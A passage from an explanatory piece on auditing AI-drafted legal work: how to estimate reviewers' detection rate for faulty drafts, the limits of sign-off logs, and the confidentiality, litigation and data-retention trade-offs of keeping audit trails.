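**detection rate ≈ faults both found ÷ faults the independent lawyer found = 18 ÷ 24 = 75%**

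If the 30 faulty drafts that reviewers caught were 75% of the total, there were about 40 faulty drafts and about ten went out uncorrected. The method assumes that all the faults are real and that the two reviews are independent. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the true detection rate is lower. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 24 faults, and the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 88%. Planting errors avoids the problem of unknown mistakes, but this method has the advantage of using real ones.

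### A sign-off can be just a click

A reviewer can fill in every field without reading anything. Even if she has to mark the passage she relied on for each check, she could mark any paragraph.

A log is therefore much more useful for detecting a skipped review than for confirming a careful one. It can show that the solicitor never opened the lease, but if she did open it, only her corrections, tests with planted errors or a later independent check can show how well she read it. A complete log may even make a poor review look convincing to a judge or client who sees five approvals and no record of how many errors the reviewer usually catches.

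Even so, a log of downloads and their times would have settled whether the lawyer in *Flycatcher* had really downloaded the cases he cited.

### Confidential logs and litigation

A full audit trail contains the client's documents, the solicitor's questions and perhaps her doubts about the case, so keeping one increases the amount of sensitive material that a thief could steal or an opponent could request. Legal privilege may protect much of a law firm's log from disclosure to an opponent, but accountants and consultants usually have weaker protection. A client who sues her solicitor can often obtain the file on her case.

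Copies held by others add to the risk. Utah's public-records law may cover material that Doctronic sends to the state, which is one reason to redact patients' identities in the monthly excerpts. Courts can also order AI providers to keep data in cases unrelated to a firm's clients. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover its Enterprise customers, so a firm's exposure may depend on which version of a product its staff use.

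A firm can limit access, encrypt the log and require its vendor not to keep a second copy. FINRA recommends procedures for returning or destroying a firm's data when a vendor's contract ends. The firm should export the logs before any data is destroyed, because they may be the only record of its drafts.

A rejected draft kept with the corrected letter is good evidence that the review before release worked, though some lawyers may prefer to keep less because a faulty draft looks bad in court. A firm that has deleted both the draft and the records of its checks has little except its staff's memories to show that it took care. Deleting relevant records once the firm expects litigation may also bring penalties.

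### Keeping enough without keeping everything

European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Logging everything forever conflicts with this, but a firm can keep an audit trail of data that it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. It still has to give a reason for each type of record and set a date for deleting it.

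A firm can often avoid making another copy. The audit trail could point to the lease in the client's file and store a digital fingerprint of it, which would show whether a document produced later is the same one. But the fingerprint cannot restore a lost document, so if the firm deletes the lease after two years and keeps the audit trail for six, nobody will be able to repeat the solicitor's check during the last four years.

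The firm can also set different deletion dates for different entries. It might keep the full letter and its sources until the deadline for a claim has passed, then keep only the model version, type of error and review time, without names. That would be enough to compare error rates over the years, but the firm should check that the remaining details don't identify a client with an unusual case.

Doctronic has promised to log every decision point while storing no patient data beyond what continuity of care and quality assurance require. If it deletes a patient's answers too soon, the log may still show that the chatbot asked about side effects, but a reviewer will not be able to tell whether the chatbot should have renewed the drug.
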